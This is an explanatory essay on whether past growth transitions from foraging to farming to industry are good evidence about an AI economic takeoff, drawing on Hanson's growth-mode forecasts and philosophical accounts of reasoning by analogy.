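# When past economic transitions count as evidence about AI takeoff

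## What were the past economic transitions, and what do people infer from them about AI?

Accounts of economic history commonly divide it into three long periods. For most of that history, people lived by hunting and gathering. About 10,000 years ago some of them began to farm, and in the eighteenth century Britain began the shift to machine production that historians call the Industrial Revolution. After each change, the world economy grew much faster than before. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat these past jumps in growth as evidence that AI may cause another. The strength of that inference depends on what someone is inferring and from which part of the record.

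### Foragers, farmers and industry

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, the economist Robin Hanson writes that the number of humans and their ancestors rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering. If that growth was steady, the population doubled about every 250,000 years.

Farming communities grew so quickly that they soon made up most of the world's people. Their population doubled roughly every 900 years, about 250 times as fast as the foragers' had. Living standards hardly moved, because more food meant more surviving children, and the larger population drove wages back down towards subsistence. Economists call such an economy Malthusian. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, Halperin finds this pattern in English wages, which stagnated from 1250 until the Industrial Revolution.

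With industry, the world economy's doubling time fell within a few centuries to about 15 years, making growth about 60 times as fast as under farming. Output also began to grow faster than population, so the average person grew richer. Halperin estimates that people now are about ten times as rich as their great-great-great-grandparents, who were only about twice as rich as people in the time of Jesus. Many countries industrialized much later than Britain, and some have still seen little sustained growth.

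A doubling time of fifteen years is at the fast end of the modern estimates. Human Progress, a website on long-run living standards, puts world output at $3.4 trillion in 1900 and $121 trillion in 2018, which is a doubling about every 23 years. Halperin gives about 35. All of these are far shorter than 900 years, so the broad picture is the same, but the choice changes any forecast made by dividing the modern figure by 60.

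No records of world output exist for the earliest periods, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population. Output per person varies little near subsistence, and DeLong used a simple relation between it and population growth to extend the estimates back to one million BC. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used this series but replaced its oldest population figures, which were forty-year-old speculations from a single source, with newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million people some 750,000 years ago. The whole series has 54 data points, so the forager doubling time rests on very few numbers and on an assumption that growth between them was steady. The genetic evidence that Hanson cites is consistent with steady growth over that period but does not show it.

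### The vocabulary of growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It rises when there are more people or when each person produces more. Writers do not always make clear whether they mean total output or output per person. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* specifies total output, but many other figures, including some below, are for output per person.

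An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current growth rate, then stays constant. An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 4.7% a year will produce 200 after 15 years, 400 after 30 and 800 after 45. If its doubling time then fell to three months, a sixtyfold speed-up, output would double four times in the next year, from 800 to 12,800. A growth mode is a long period of roughly steady growth that ends in a shift to much faster growth. The 45 years at 4.7% are one mode, and the faster growth after the shift is another.

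It is easy to underestimate how much small differences in yearly growth matter. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to ask first how much richer they expect the world to be in 15 years, then work out the yearly rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and at that rate people would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* defines "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years.

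Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from modest effects to transforming the economy or outrunning human abilities. One can happen without the other. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, as saying that growth will probably stay at 5% a year until catastrophe. On that view, takeoff would happen without a shift to faster economic growth, so past shifts of that kind would not be precedents for it.

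### Six conclusions from one history

People draw at least six conclusions about AI from the growth record. These are easy to confuse because one writer often holds several at once. Hanson's *Spectrum* article contains all six.

1. A faster growth mode is possible. This is the most modest of them. Someone who dismisses another jump because growth has been steady for 150 years is leaving out most of the record. Holden Karnofsky uses the history in this way in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, and claims only that a future growth explosion is plausible, meaning worth taking seriously and investigating. Karnofsky thinks the point holds whether past growth accelerated continuously or moved in separate modes, though a little less firmly in the case of separate modes. The Open Philanthropy report (the funder now calls itself Coefficient Giving) includes a similar argument from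 ignorance: a person who trusts no detailed theory of growth should still give some probability to an explosion, because the pace has risen so much before. "Some" could be a very small number.

2. AI will cause the next jump. A series of output figures does not identify causes, and Hanson is explicit about this in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. History contains perhaps five such jumps, even if one counts changes that came before humans, while anyone can think up thousands of feedback loops that might speed up growth. Being able to imagine one of them, such as machines that design smarter machines, is therefore almost no reason to expect it to start the next mode. Hanson's own case for AI comes from growth theory. Factories can double the stock of physical capital in weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and the number of workers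 grows slowly. Machines that could stand in for nearly all workers would remove that limit.

3. The jump will come at about a certain date. Hanson counts doublings. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and by the time of the *Spectrum* article it had doubled about ten times under industry, which would make the next mode overdue. If one goes by the growth of animal brains before humans, which ran to 16 doublings, the date is around 2075. All this supposes that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. That could be true even if AI has nothing to do with the next mode, and false even if AI starts it.

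4. Growth will be faster by about a certain factor. Hanson takes the factors of the last two transitions, 60 and 250, and concludes that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months. The published range fits a starting point nearer six years, which is the doubling time that Hanson's statistical model assigns to industry once its transition is complete. A far larger gap opens when someone picks different precedents. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calibrates the effect of AI on three industrial revolutions, those of steam, of late nineteenth-century technology and of computing. By its estimates the second raised annual growth from 0.54% to 1.20% and the third raised it to 2.50%, so that a new revolution of that kind would roughly double the growth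 rate.

5. The change will be abrupt. Each earlier switch, Hanson observes, took less time than the economy had previously needed to double once. If the next were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the speeds involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend. Abruptness and final speed are separate matters. An economy could drift over a century towards doubling every month, or it could move from 2% growth to 5% in a single year.

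6. Some people will gain and others will lose. Hanson expects the owners of land and of machine-making businesses to grow rich at about the speed of the economy, while human labour stops earning most of the world's income. Others look to the wages of early industrial Britain. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and began to keep pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century. There is a less gloomy reading of part of this. *Explosive growth from substitution* points out that Britain's population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, which in medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter, so that flat wages concealed a good deal of progress. Theory leaves the matter open for AI: in the models that Trammell and Korinek review,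 full automation raises growth dramatically, but wages may go up or down.

These claims need different evidence. Counts of doublings are evidence about the date of the next transition, not about wages. A wage series from Lancashire may be a fair guide to who loses from automation without giving any reason to expect GWP to accelerate. Someone can accept that a faster growth mode is possible while rejecting every number in Hanson's forecast.

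Public statements usually combine claims about cause, size and abruptness. For example, in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed an open letter warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). It is doubtful that the letter uses the Industrial Revolution as evidence. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) notes that people sometimes use it merely as a measure of how large an effect might be. Others use it to show that new technology can by itself change the growth of the whole world economy, or as one step in a sequence to extend. Comparing sizes doesn't require similar causes, but the other two uses require the cases to be alike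 in some relevant way.

### The same revolution on both sides

The Industrial Revolution is also cited as the leading precedent for two opposite forecasts. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, presents the case for a jump in growth and then disputes it. Output per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652, and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. The argument is that nobody in 1650 had a precedent for this roughly fifteenfold acceleration, so people today should hesitate to rule out a tenfold one. Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading, because single years of growth at ten times the average were fairly common before the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer now. An acceleration equally large relative to normal fluctuations in growth would bring the leading economies to about 2.8%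 a year.

Other writers take the period as a reason to expect slow change. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, puts British growth in its strongest years at 2.3% a year, almost exactly the American average since 2000. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought its gains only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and cite the slow spread of past technologies in predicting that AI's economic effects will take decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they call AI transformative but still expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change.

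Both sides have their numbers right. Growth rose fifteenfold, from 0.07% to about 1% a year, and at 1% a year output per person takes almost 70 years to double. The change was large as a ratio but slow relative to a working life. Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes the rise in English productivity growth as happening in "the blink of an eye" on the scale of human history, and dates it to within about 50 years of 1800. One side applies the ratio to AI and the other applies the timescale, but neither has yet explained why the feature it chose should recur rather than the other.

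Current forecasts differ about as widely as the precedents. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) reports three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and double digits extremely unlikely, while the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% a year or more. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that the two camps remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the disagreement may come more from their starting beliefs than from their beliefs about AI. Halperin frames the choice of starting point as whether to anchor to the last 150 years, when output per person in the United States grew by a steady 2% a year, or to the much longer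 period over which growth sped up. Settling that question requires a way to tell when one similarity between two cases is a reason to expect another, rather than more data on the past.

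## What makes an argument from analogy good evidence?

An argument from analogy starts from known similarities between two cases and concludes that they are alike in some further way. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have inhabitants too. The inference from the farming and industrial transitions to AI has the same form. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell good analogies from bad ones. None has won general agreement, but the objections to each are instructive.

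### The parts of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument from analogy. The source, S, resembles the target, T, in certain known respects. S also has a further feature, Q. Therefore T has Q as well, or something similar to Q. The conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true. In Reid's argument, S is the Earth, T is a planet such as Mars, and Q is life. In the growth argument, S is a past transition, T is AI, and Q may be a jump in growth or the jump's size, speed or effect on wages.

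The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Hesse's "horizontal" relations are the similarities and differences between the two cases. For example, Earth and Mars both have moons. Her "vertical" relations connect features of a single case, as when a planet's temperature affects whether anything can live there. Much of the later debate has been about which kind of relation matters more.

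In Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the positive analogy is the set of features that the cases share, and the negative analogy is the set in which they differ. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target. The feature being inferred always belongs to this third set, since a feature already checked in the target would not need to be inferred. Keynes also distinguished the known analogy from the total analogy that complete knowledge would reveal. For AI the gap between them is wide, because the systems that would transform the economy mostly do not exist yet.

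Keynes observed that a bold conclusion needs more evidence than a modest one. Hume expected eggs that look alike to taste alike, and would have had less reason to expect them both to taste alike and to be equally nourishing. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. If there is a 40% chance that AI will start a faster growth mode, and a 25% chance that output will double every month if it does, the chance of both is 10%. A forecast that names the cause, date, size and abruptness of the next jump has four parts, and each lowers the probability that the whole forecast is right.

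Keynes also observed that new cases strengthen a generalisation mainly by differing from the old ones. Each new case that differs removes an accidental resemblance that might have explained the outcome, so one very different case can be worth more than many similar ones. The growth record does fairly well by this standard, since farming and industry have little in common on the surface. But the two transitions still share some features. In both, people did all the inventing and nearly all the work that took judgement, and AI might end that. The generalisation "a major new way of producing things speeds up growth" does not mention this feature, and nobody can tell from two cases that share it whether the faster growth depended on it.

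### Why counting similarities fails

The simplest way to grade an analogy is to count the properties that two things share. John Stuart Mill held that if they agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that properties have no natural unit. The Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun and both obey gravity, which could count as one similarity or two, since gravity keeps them in orbit. The properties people list also aren't a random sample, because advocates of an analogy look for similarities and critics look for differences.

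Counting similarities more carefully would not help, because some similarities provide no evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to lines. In both cases, everything matches itself; if A matches B, then B matches A; and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines are likely to be found in groups too, and adding more logical similarities of this kind would not make the conclusion any less absurd.

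Two inferences can also rest on the same similarities and differ in strength. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine two 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same model. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but one being red is no reason to think the other is. The difference must come from how the shared features bear on each conclusion, since price depends on make, model and age but colour doesn't.

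Reid's argument has a different weakness. The similarities on the list may well be relevant, but Reid did not know many other things about the planets, such as whether they had air, water or a tolerable temperature. Mill rejected the argument for that reason. The philosopher Susan Stebbing judged it less harshly because Reid claimed so little. Textbook rules support both verdicts, since ignorance weakens an analogy and a modest conclusion makes it easier to accept. The textbooks do not explain how to weigh one rule against the other.

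The growth argument needs more than a list of ways in which AI resembles steam power, because even a long list would not show that any of the similarities had anything to do with growth. A critic's list of differences would have the same problem.

### Causes and structure

Hesse restricted the kinds of similarity that count by setting three conditions for a good analogy in science. First, the source and the target must share observable properties. Second, those properties must be causally related, within the source, to the feature being projected onto the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Under the third condition, physicists had to give up the comparison between heat and a flowing fluid once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

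Observable similarity is the easiest requirement to give up. Mathematicians routinely reason by analogy about things nobody can observe, and physicists have made good use of cases that share only an equation. For example, the current in a wire and the flow in a pipe obey laws of the same form, in which the difference in voltage or pressure equals the current or flow multiplied by a constant.

The causal condition is more important, but critics have argued that it is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" studied in laboratories, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed rods attracted the fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. This was a good argument even though nobody knew of a causal connection between the twelve properties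 and the attraction to pointed rods, so the condition can be too strict. Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that it can also be too lax. Water waves and sound waves both need a medium to carry them, and the link between wave and medium is plainly causal. From this, physicists wrongly concluded that light waves must have a medium too, which they named the ether.

Hesse's causal condition rules out projecting anything from the growth record's output figures alone. Franklin's example doesn't justify an exception, because he had a dozen precise matches and could propose an experiment ("Let the experiment be made"). The growth record has only two or three transitions, and nobody can rerun them.

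Whether a difference is "essential", in the sense Hesse's last condition requires, depends on the conclusion being drawn. Rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions, but facts about rectangles are often a good guide to facts about boxes.

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) proposes that people understand an analogy by carrying over relations between objects and ignoring most properties of the individual objects. Told that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that electrons go round the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The Sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass is connected to attraction and orbits, so only that carries over to the atom. Gentner named this preference the systematicity principle, and Gentner (2025),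 in *Analogy*, still treats it as central to how people choose which similarities to attend to.

Systematicity does not measure the strength of evidence, because a better-connected match can support a weaker inference. This can happen when the two cases share a feature that makes the outcome less likely, as in an example from the planetary scientist Christopher McKay. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is the closer match to Antarctica because it is freezing, whereas Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was the more likely place to find it.

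Holyoak, Lee and Lu raise a related difficulty in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*. If we replace "cause" with "and" in the statement that the Sun's greater mass and its pull cause the planets to revolve, the statement keeps the same structure but loses most of the reason to expect anything similar in an atom. Gentner did not offer structure-mapping as a test of truth, however. A note in the 1983 paper describes the plausibility of an analogy's conclusions as "a separate matter" from how people interpret the analogy.

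The theory is still useful as a warning. One story about farming is that more food fed more people, who found better ways to farm, which produced more food. A parallel story about AI is that better AI raises output, which pays for more computers, which produce better AI. People find an analogy compelling when it matches step for step like this, but the match is no evidence that the AI loop will run, or that it will run as strongly as the farming one. McKay's point applies too. Farmers depended on scarce land, and AI depends on electricity and chips, which may also be scarce. That makes AI more like farming, but it is a reason to expect less growth from AI.

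### The link inside the source

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford entry, starts from the vertical relations instead and requires an analogy to pass two tests. The first is prior association, a clear link within the source between the shared features and the projected one. The link can be causal, but it can also be a proof, an explanation or a strong correlation, so Franklin's argument passes this test. The second is potential for generalization, which means that nobody knows of a compelling reason why the same kind of link could not hold in the target.

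Here is an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests by analogy that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) starts with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest at x = c/2, where the sides are equal. The proof uses a formula for perimeter, a formula for area, the fact that the perimeter is fixed, and a method for finding a maximum. Each of these has a counterpart for boxes, so the conjecture about cubes deserves to be taken seriously. The proof doesn't use colour, size or the number of dimensions, so these don't affect the analogy.

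A critic can use the same procedure to find the differences between source and target that weaken the argument. These are critical differences, which are known differences in a feature on which the prior association depends. Bartha requires that at least one of these features be present in the target and that none be known to be absent. Features that nobody has been able to check do not count against the argument.

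That last allowance is the account's weak point, because the less someone knows about the target, the fewer critical differences they can find and the easier the test is to pass. Reid's argument might have passed in 1785 for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the model may be "too vague or too permissive". This is a serious worry for AI, where so much belongs to the neutral analogy. The weakness does less harm because Bartha claims only that when an argument passes the test, its conclusion is worth investigating.

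Still, requiring a prior association is useful when applied to the growth record, because the comparison with AI means nothing definite until a person commits to a view of why growth sped up in the past. Suppose that farming sped up growth because extra food allowed the population to grow, and the extra people then produced more food. The critical feature would be that output could be turned into more producers. Higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children, which would be a critical difference if only people could be producers. It would not be critical if AI systems could do the same work and factories could make the hardware to run them. If growth instead sped up because of something peculiar to farming, such as the habit of settling in one place, the argument fails, since AI has nothing that corresponds to it.

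### Local facts and general rules

Norton doubts that any general test can identify good arguments from analogy. Norton argues that each new version of the rules leaves some of the judgement to intuition, and that philosophers respond by adding more rules. Even the two-part test needs separate standards for what makes a good causal claim, a good explanation or a good correlation. On Norton's view, an inference from one case to another is good when some fact covers both cases and justifies the inference. Norton calls this the fact of analogy, and finding it is a task for the relevant science, not for logic.

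Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon is the model case. Through a telescope, he saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and grow until they joined it. On Earth the Sun lights the mountain tops before the plains, so Galileo concluded that these too were peaks, and calculated that the highest rose about four miles. Norton's chapter *Analogy* reconstructs the inference as resting on the fact that the dark patches on the Moon are shadows cast by straight rays of light. Given that fact, the rest follows by geometry, so the resemblance to the Earth hardly matters, and Galileo could have used a person's head turning in lamplight instead.

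The same chapter describes a case closer to the problem with growth forecasts. In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid, since both hold together as if by surface tension. The textbook writers John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed similarities and differences between the two, but they tested the analogy by comparing its predictions with measurements, not by weighing the lists against each other. The model predicted the energy levels of excited nuclei poorly, but it predicted well the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. There is no reason to expect analogies from economic history to be reliable on every question either. They could be informative about whether growth can speed up but worthless for predicting when.

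Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, but replies that Norton has often put things in the wrong order. People who reason by analogy at an early stage are usually still looking for a fact that covers both cases. In the nineteenth century, for example, some physicists thought that atoms might give off light at fixed frequencies the way a tuning fork gives off sound, and they searched for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable to try. On Norton's account, though, they had no warrant for it, because the only support for the covering fact was the analogy itself.

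Bartha seems right about what is reasonable to investigate, and Norton about what is safe to rely on. People who argue from the growth record to AI are mostly in the same position as the tuning-fork physicists. Economists still disagree about why growth sped up in the past, so no settled law covers both a past transition and AI. The comparison can suggest what such a law might look like and where to look for it, but it can't substitute for one.

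Davies and Russell worked out what a covering fact would have to be for the inference to become certain. It is knowledge that one set of features settles another, which they call a determination rule. In the simplest form, for any two cases x and y,

if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

For the two Mustangs, F is the make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and G is the price. Someone who knows the rule and the price of one car can deduce the price of the other. The rule alone doesn't give that price, so the first car still provides information. Davies and Russell insist on this, since there would be no point in looking at the first car if general knowledge already implied the second car's price.

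The scheme explains why some analogies are so strong, but it rarely applies to the hard ones. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine had been known to do, and guessed that it might also relieve pain. It did, and it is now known as pethidine or meperidine. Schaumann had no list of all the features that determine whether a drug relieves pain. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance*, a 1988 follow-up, proposes a statistical version of the rule, called uniformity, for cases where the features do not fully determine the outcome.

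The obstacle is greater still for AI and economic growth. The rule allows an inference only when the two cases agree on everything in F. An economy's growth rate depends at least on the size of its workforce, its stock of machines and its state of knowledge, and England in 1750 and the world of the 2020s differ greatly on all three. An economist could replace the rule with a formula that gives the growth rate for any values of those inputs. But the formula might then give a forecast by itself, and it is unclear whether the past cases would add anything to it.

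### Plausible and probable

People who disagree about the growth record often disagree about what it is supposed to establish. A plausible claim has only passed a first screening, while a probable one has some degree of support, given either as a number or by comparison with a rival. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell. He suggested that electrical force might therefore weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. His argument gave a reason to choose one law from the many that fitted what people knew at the time, without needing to assign it a numerical probability.

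The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends keeping the two ideas apart, because no one has found a good way to translate one into the other. There is even some doubt whether an analogy can count as evidence in the strict Bayesian sense of something that raises a claim's probability.

Bartha's defence of analogy shows why plausibility is easier to establish. Someone who knew only as much about the source as people now know about the target would, in hindsight, have been wrong to dismiss the outcome, because it went on to happen. The target now looks the same in every respect known to matter, so dismissing the outcome there would also be a mistake. Applied to growth, the argument requires a hypothetical person in about 1700 who knew as much about the coming of industry as people now know about AI. That person would have been wrong to rule out a great acceleration, so it would also be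 wrong to rule one out today.

This is a reasonable argument against dismissing a jump in growth, but it doesn't show how probable one is. It starts from a case in which growth sped up and leaves out the times when a promising new technology appeared and growth continued much as before. Estimating the probability of a jump requires knowing how often the features people now see in AI led to one and how often they didn't. A single past case can't provide those frequencies, however closely it matches AI. An analogy may be enough to support Karnofsky's claim that a growth explosion is plausible, but to support his dates and multiples, Hanson also needs the frequencies or a theory that can replace them.

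### Questions for the growth record

The accounts differ in theory more than in what they would have a careful reader check. Six questions cover most of it.

1. Which conclusion about AI is someone drawing: that growth can jump, that AI will make it jump, when, by how much, how abruptly, or who gains?
2. In the past transition, what linked the shared features to that outcome, and how good is the evidence for the link?
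3. Does AI have the features on which the link depends, or is there a critical difference?
4. Do any of the shared features work against the conclusion, as cold does in the case of Mars?
5. How varied are the past cases that support the conclusion, and are there others with the same features and a different outcome?
6. Does the argument make the conclusion plausible or probable, and does the past case supply anything that a general theory of growth would not?

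We can record the answers in Hesse's table. The version below adds a column for the status of each row. A row is open if informed people disagree about it or nobody yet knows the answer, and a question mark stands for a feature someone might want to project.

| Farming or industry (source) | AI (target) | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| People took up a major new way of producing things | People are taking up a major new way of producing things | Shared |
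| People did all the inventing and nearly all the work that took judgement | AI systems do some of both | Known difference |
| Most people lived near subsistence beforehand | The average person is many times richer | Known difference |
| Extra output supported more people (farming) or paid for more machines (industry) | Extra output pays for more chips and power stations | Open: can these take the place of workers? |
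| Land held back farming, and the supply of workers held back industry | Electricity, chips or tasks that only people can do may hold back AI | Open: how tightly? |
| New methods took generations to spread | Software spreads quickly, but organisations may change slowly | Open: which sets the pace? |
| Growth became about 250 times as fast (farming) or 60 times as fast (industry) | ? | Projected |
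| The change took less time than the economy had needed to double | ? | Projected |
| Real wages in Britain stagnated for decades (industry) | ? | Projected |

The left-hand column covers both farming and industry, which have different entries in two of the open rows. An argument that takes its link from farming and its multiple from industry is therefore not based on any single case. How much a known difference weakens an argument also depends on what the argument projects. The end of Malthusian conditions is a critical difference for anyone who projects stagnant living standards from farming to AI, but it doesn't matter to someone who expects growth to speed up because factories can build machines that do the work of people.

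## How does one get from a few growth modes to a forecast?

In his 2000 paper on growth modes, Hanson tries to get the missing frequencies from the growth record. He fits curves to estimates of world output, measures how much growth sped up from each mode to the next, and assumes that the next speed-up will be of the same kind. The figures below come from the May 2000 web version. Revised versions with more cautious wording followed in October and December.

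### Fitting the curves

Hanson's series measures world output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. The series has few points from the foraging period, and the date of one of them is partly a matter of choice. The estimate of half a million people applies to the whole stretch from one million to 500,000 BC, and Hanson entered it at the midpoint. If there were four million people when farming began, the population doubled about every 220,000 years before that midpoint and every 250,000 years after it, which looks steady. If Hanson had entered the same estimate at one million BC, the doubling times would be about 180,000 and 330,000 years, and growth would seem to have slowed by nearly half.

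Hanson's first model adds up four exponential terms:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + A₃·2^(t/D₃) + A₄·2^(t/D₄)

W is world output, each D is a doubling time and each A sets the size of a term at the starting date. Each term grows at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing term starts out negligible, overtakes the others one by one, and then largely determines the growth rate of the whole economy. The best fit has an average error of 1.8%. The best curve in which growth accelerates smoothly has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

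Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that this equation, read as history, implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. That is hard to believe of industry, because a term that doubles every 15 years and overtakes the rest in 1903 would have been smaller than one person's output at some point in the fifteenth century. Roodman adds that a system of growth equations could produce a sum of this form, but Hanson does not appeal to one, so his sum describes the data without explaining them.

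One of the four terms also has no obvious meaning. It has a doubling time of 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson's table labels it "??". It seems to be there only because a plain sum switches quickly from one term to the next, whereas industrialization was gradual. Hanson therefore tried a second model with three modes, joined by a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing can replace another in production. For an old mode x and a new mode y, the formula is

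C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is whichever mode is larger, so the switch is instant. When a is close to zero, the two modes complement each other and the switch is slow. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. The weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a), which rises more slowly when a is small. Hanson's fit gives a = 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The weight on farming therefore rises from a tenth to nine tenths in about 2,400 years, which is short compared with the foragers' doubling time. The weight on industry takes about 430 years to make the same rise and was only at one half in 2020.

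The table gives both fits. A speed-up of 7.2 doublings means that growth became 2^7.2, or about 147, times as fast.

| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Speed-up (doublings) | Doubling time, three modes | Speed-up (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 7.2 | 224,000 years | 7.3 |
| Farming | 860 years | 8.1 | 909 years | 7.9 |
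| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.9 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1.9 | 6.3 years | 7.2 |

The top row is based on fossils rather than economic data. The fossils suggest that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson treats this as the growth mode before human foraging, but concedes that it "isn't directly comparable" with growth in output. In the bottom row, the three-mode model gives 6.3 years instead of the observed 15 because in that model the economy is still in the middle of a long acceleration.

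Hanson prefers the three-mode model. It has an average error of 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the other model, which has the same number of adjustable parameters. This difference in fit is small, but the two models lead to very different forecasts.

### The assumption behind the forecast

A curve fitted to the past contains no information about a mode that has not begun. To forecast one, Hanson assumes that at each transition the size of the speed-up, and the amount of growth before the next transition, are "drawn again from the same constant-in-time distributions". Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that their order and identity do not matter. Under this assumption, shuffling the labels on 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 would not change the forecast, even though the first of the three jumps was biological, the second took place among people living near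 subsistence, and the third raised living standards.

Industry's fitted doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. Dividing by 2^7.2, 2^7.3 and 2^7.9 gives next doubling times of about 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate" of an amazingly fast growth rate. He also sketches a hypothetical transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth that year would be 6% above its previous rate, so an economy growing at 5% would grow at 5.3%. Within six years, output would have multiplied by more than it had in the previous two million years.

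If the next transition is a draw from this distribution, so is the one after it. If each mode lasts about eight doublings, the mode after next would double output roughly every two hours, and an infinite series of modes would end within four months of the first switch. Roodman argues that a cascade of such revolutions ends in a singularity, so a theory built from periods of steady growth has the same outcome as one of smooth acceleration. Hanson thinks an infinite series is unreasonable and expects physical limits to stop the process within a few decades at most. But then the distribution must change at some point, and the data don't show whether that happens before or after the next mode.

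Hanson's explanations of past growth modes do not show why successive modes should follow a regular pattern. His simplest explanation of why faster modes did not start earlier is that each needs an economy of some minimum size, density or technical level. In a variant, larger economies make more attempts and so find the new mode sooner. Either could explain why farming and industry had to wait, but neither implies that the thresholds are evenly spaced or that crossing one always speeds up growth by a similar factor. A passage from Hanson's later *Spectrum* article, reproduced by Econlib (2008), says that growth within an era slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy lets people explore more of them. It does not explain the size of the jump between modes. Holden Karnofsky finds the forecast reasonable as a best guess, but concedes in the Cold Takes essay that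 there aren't very strong reasons to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern.

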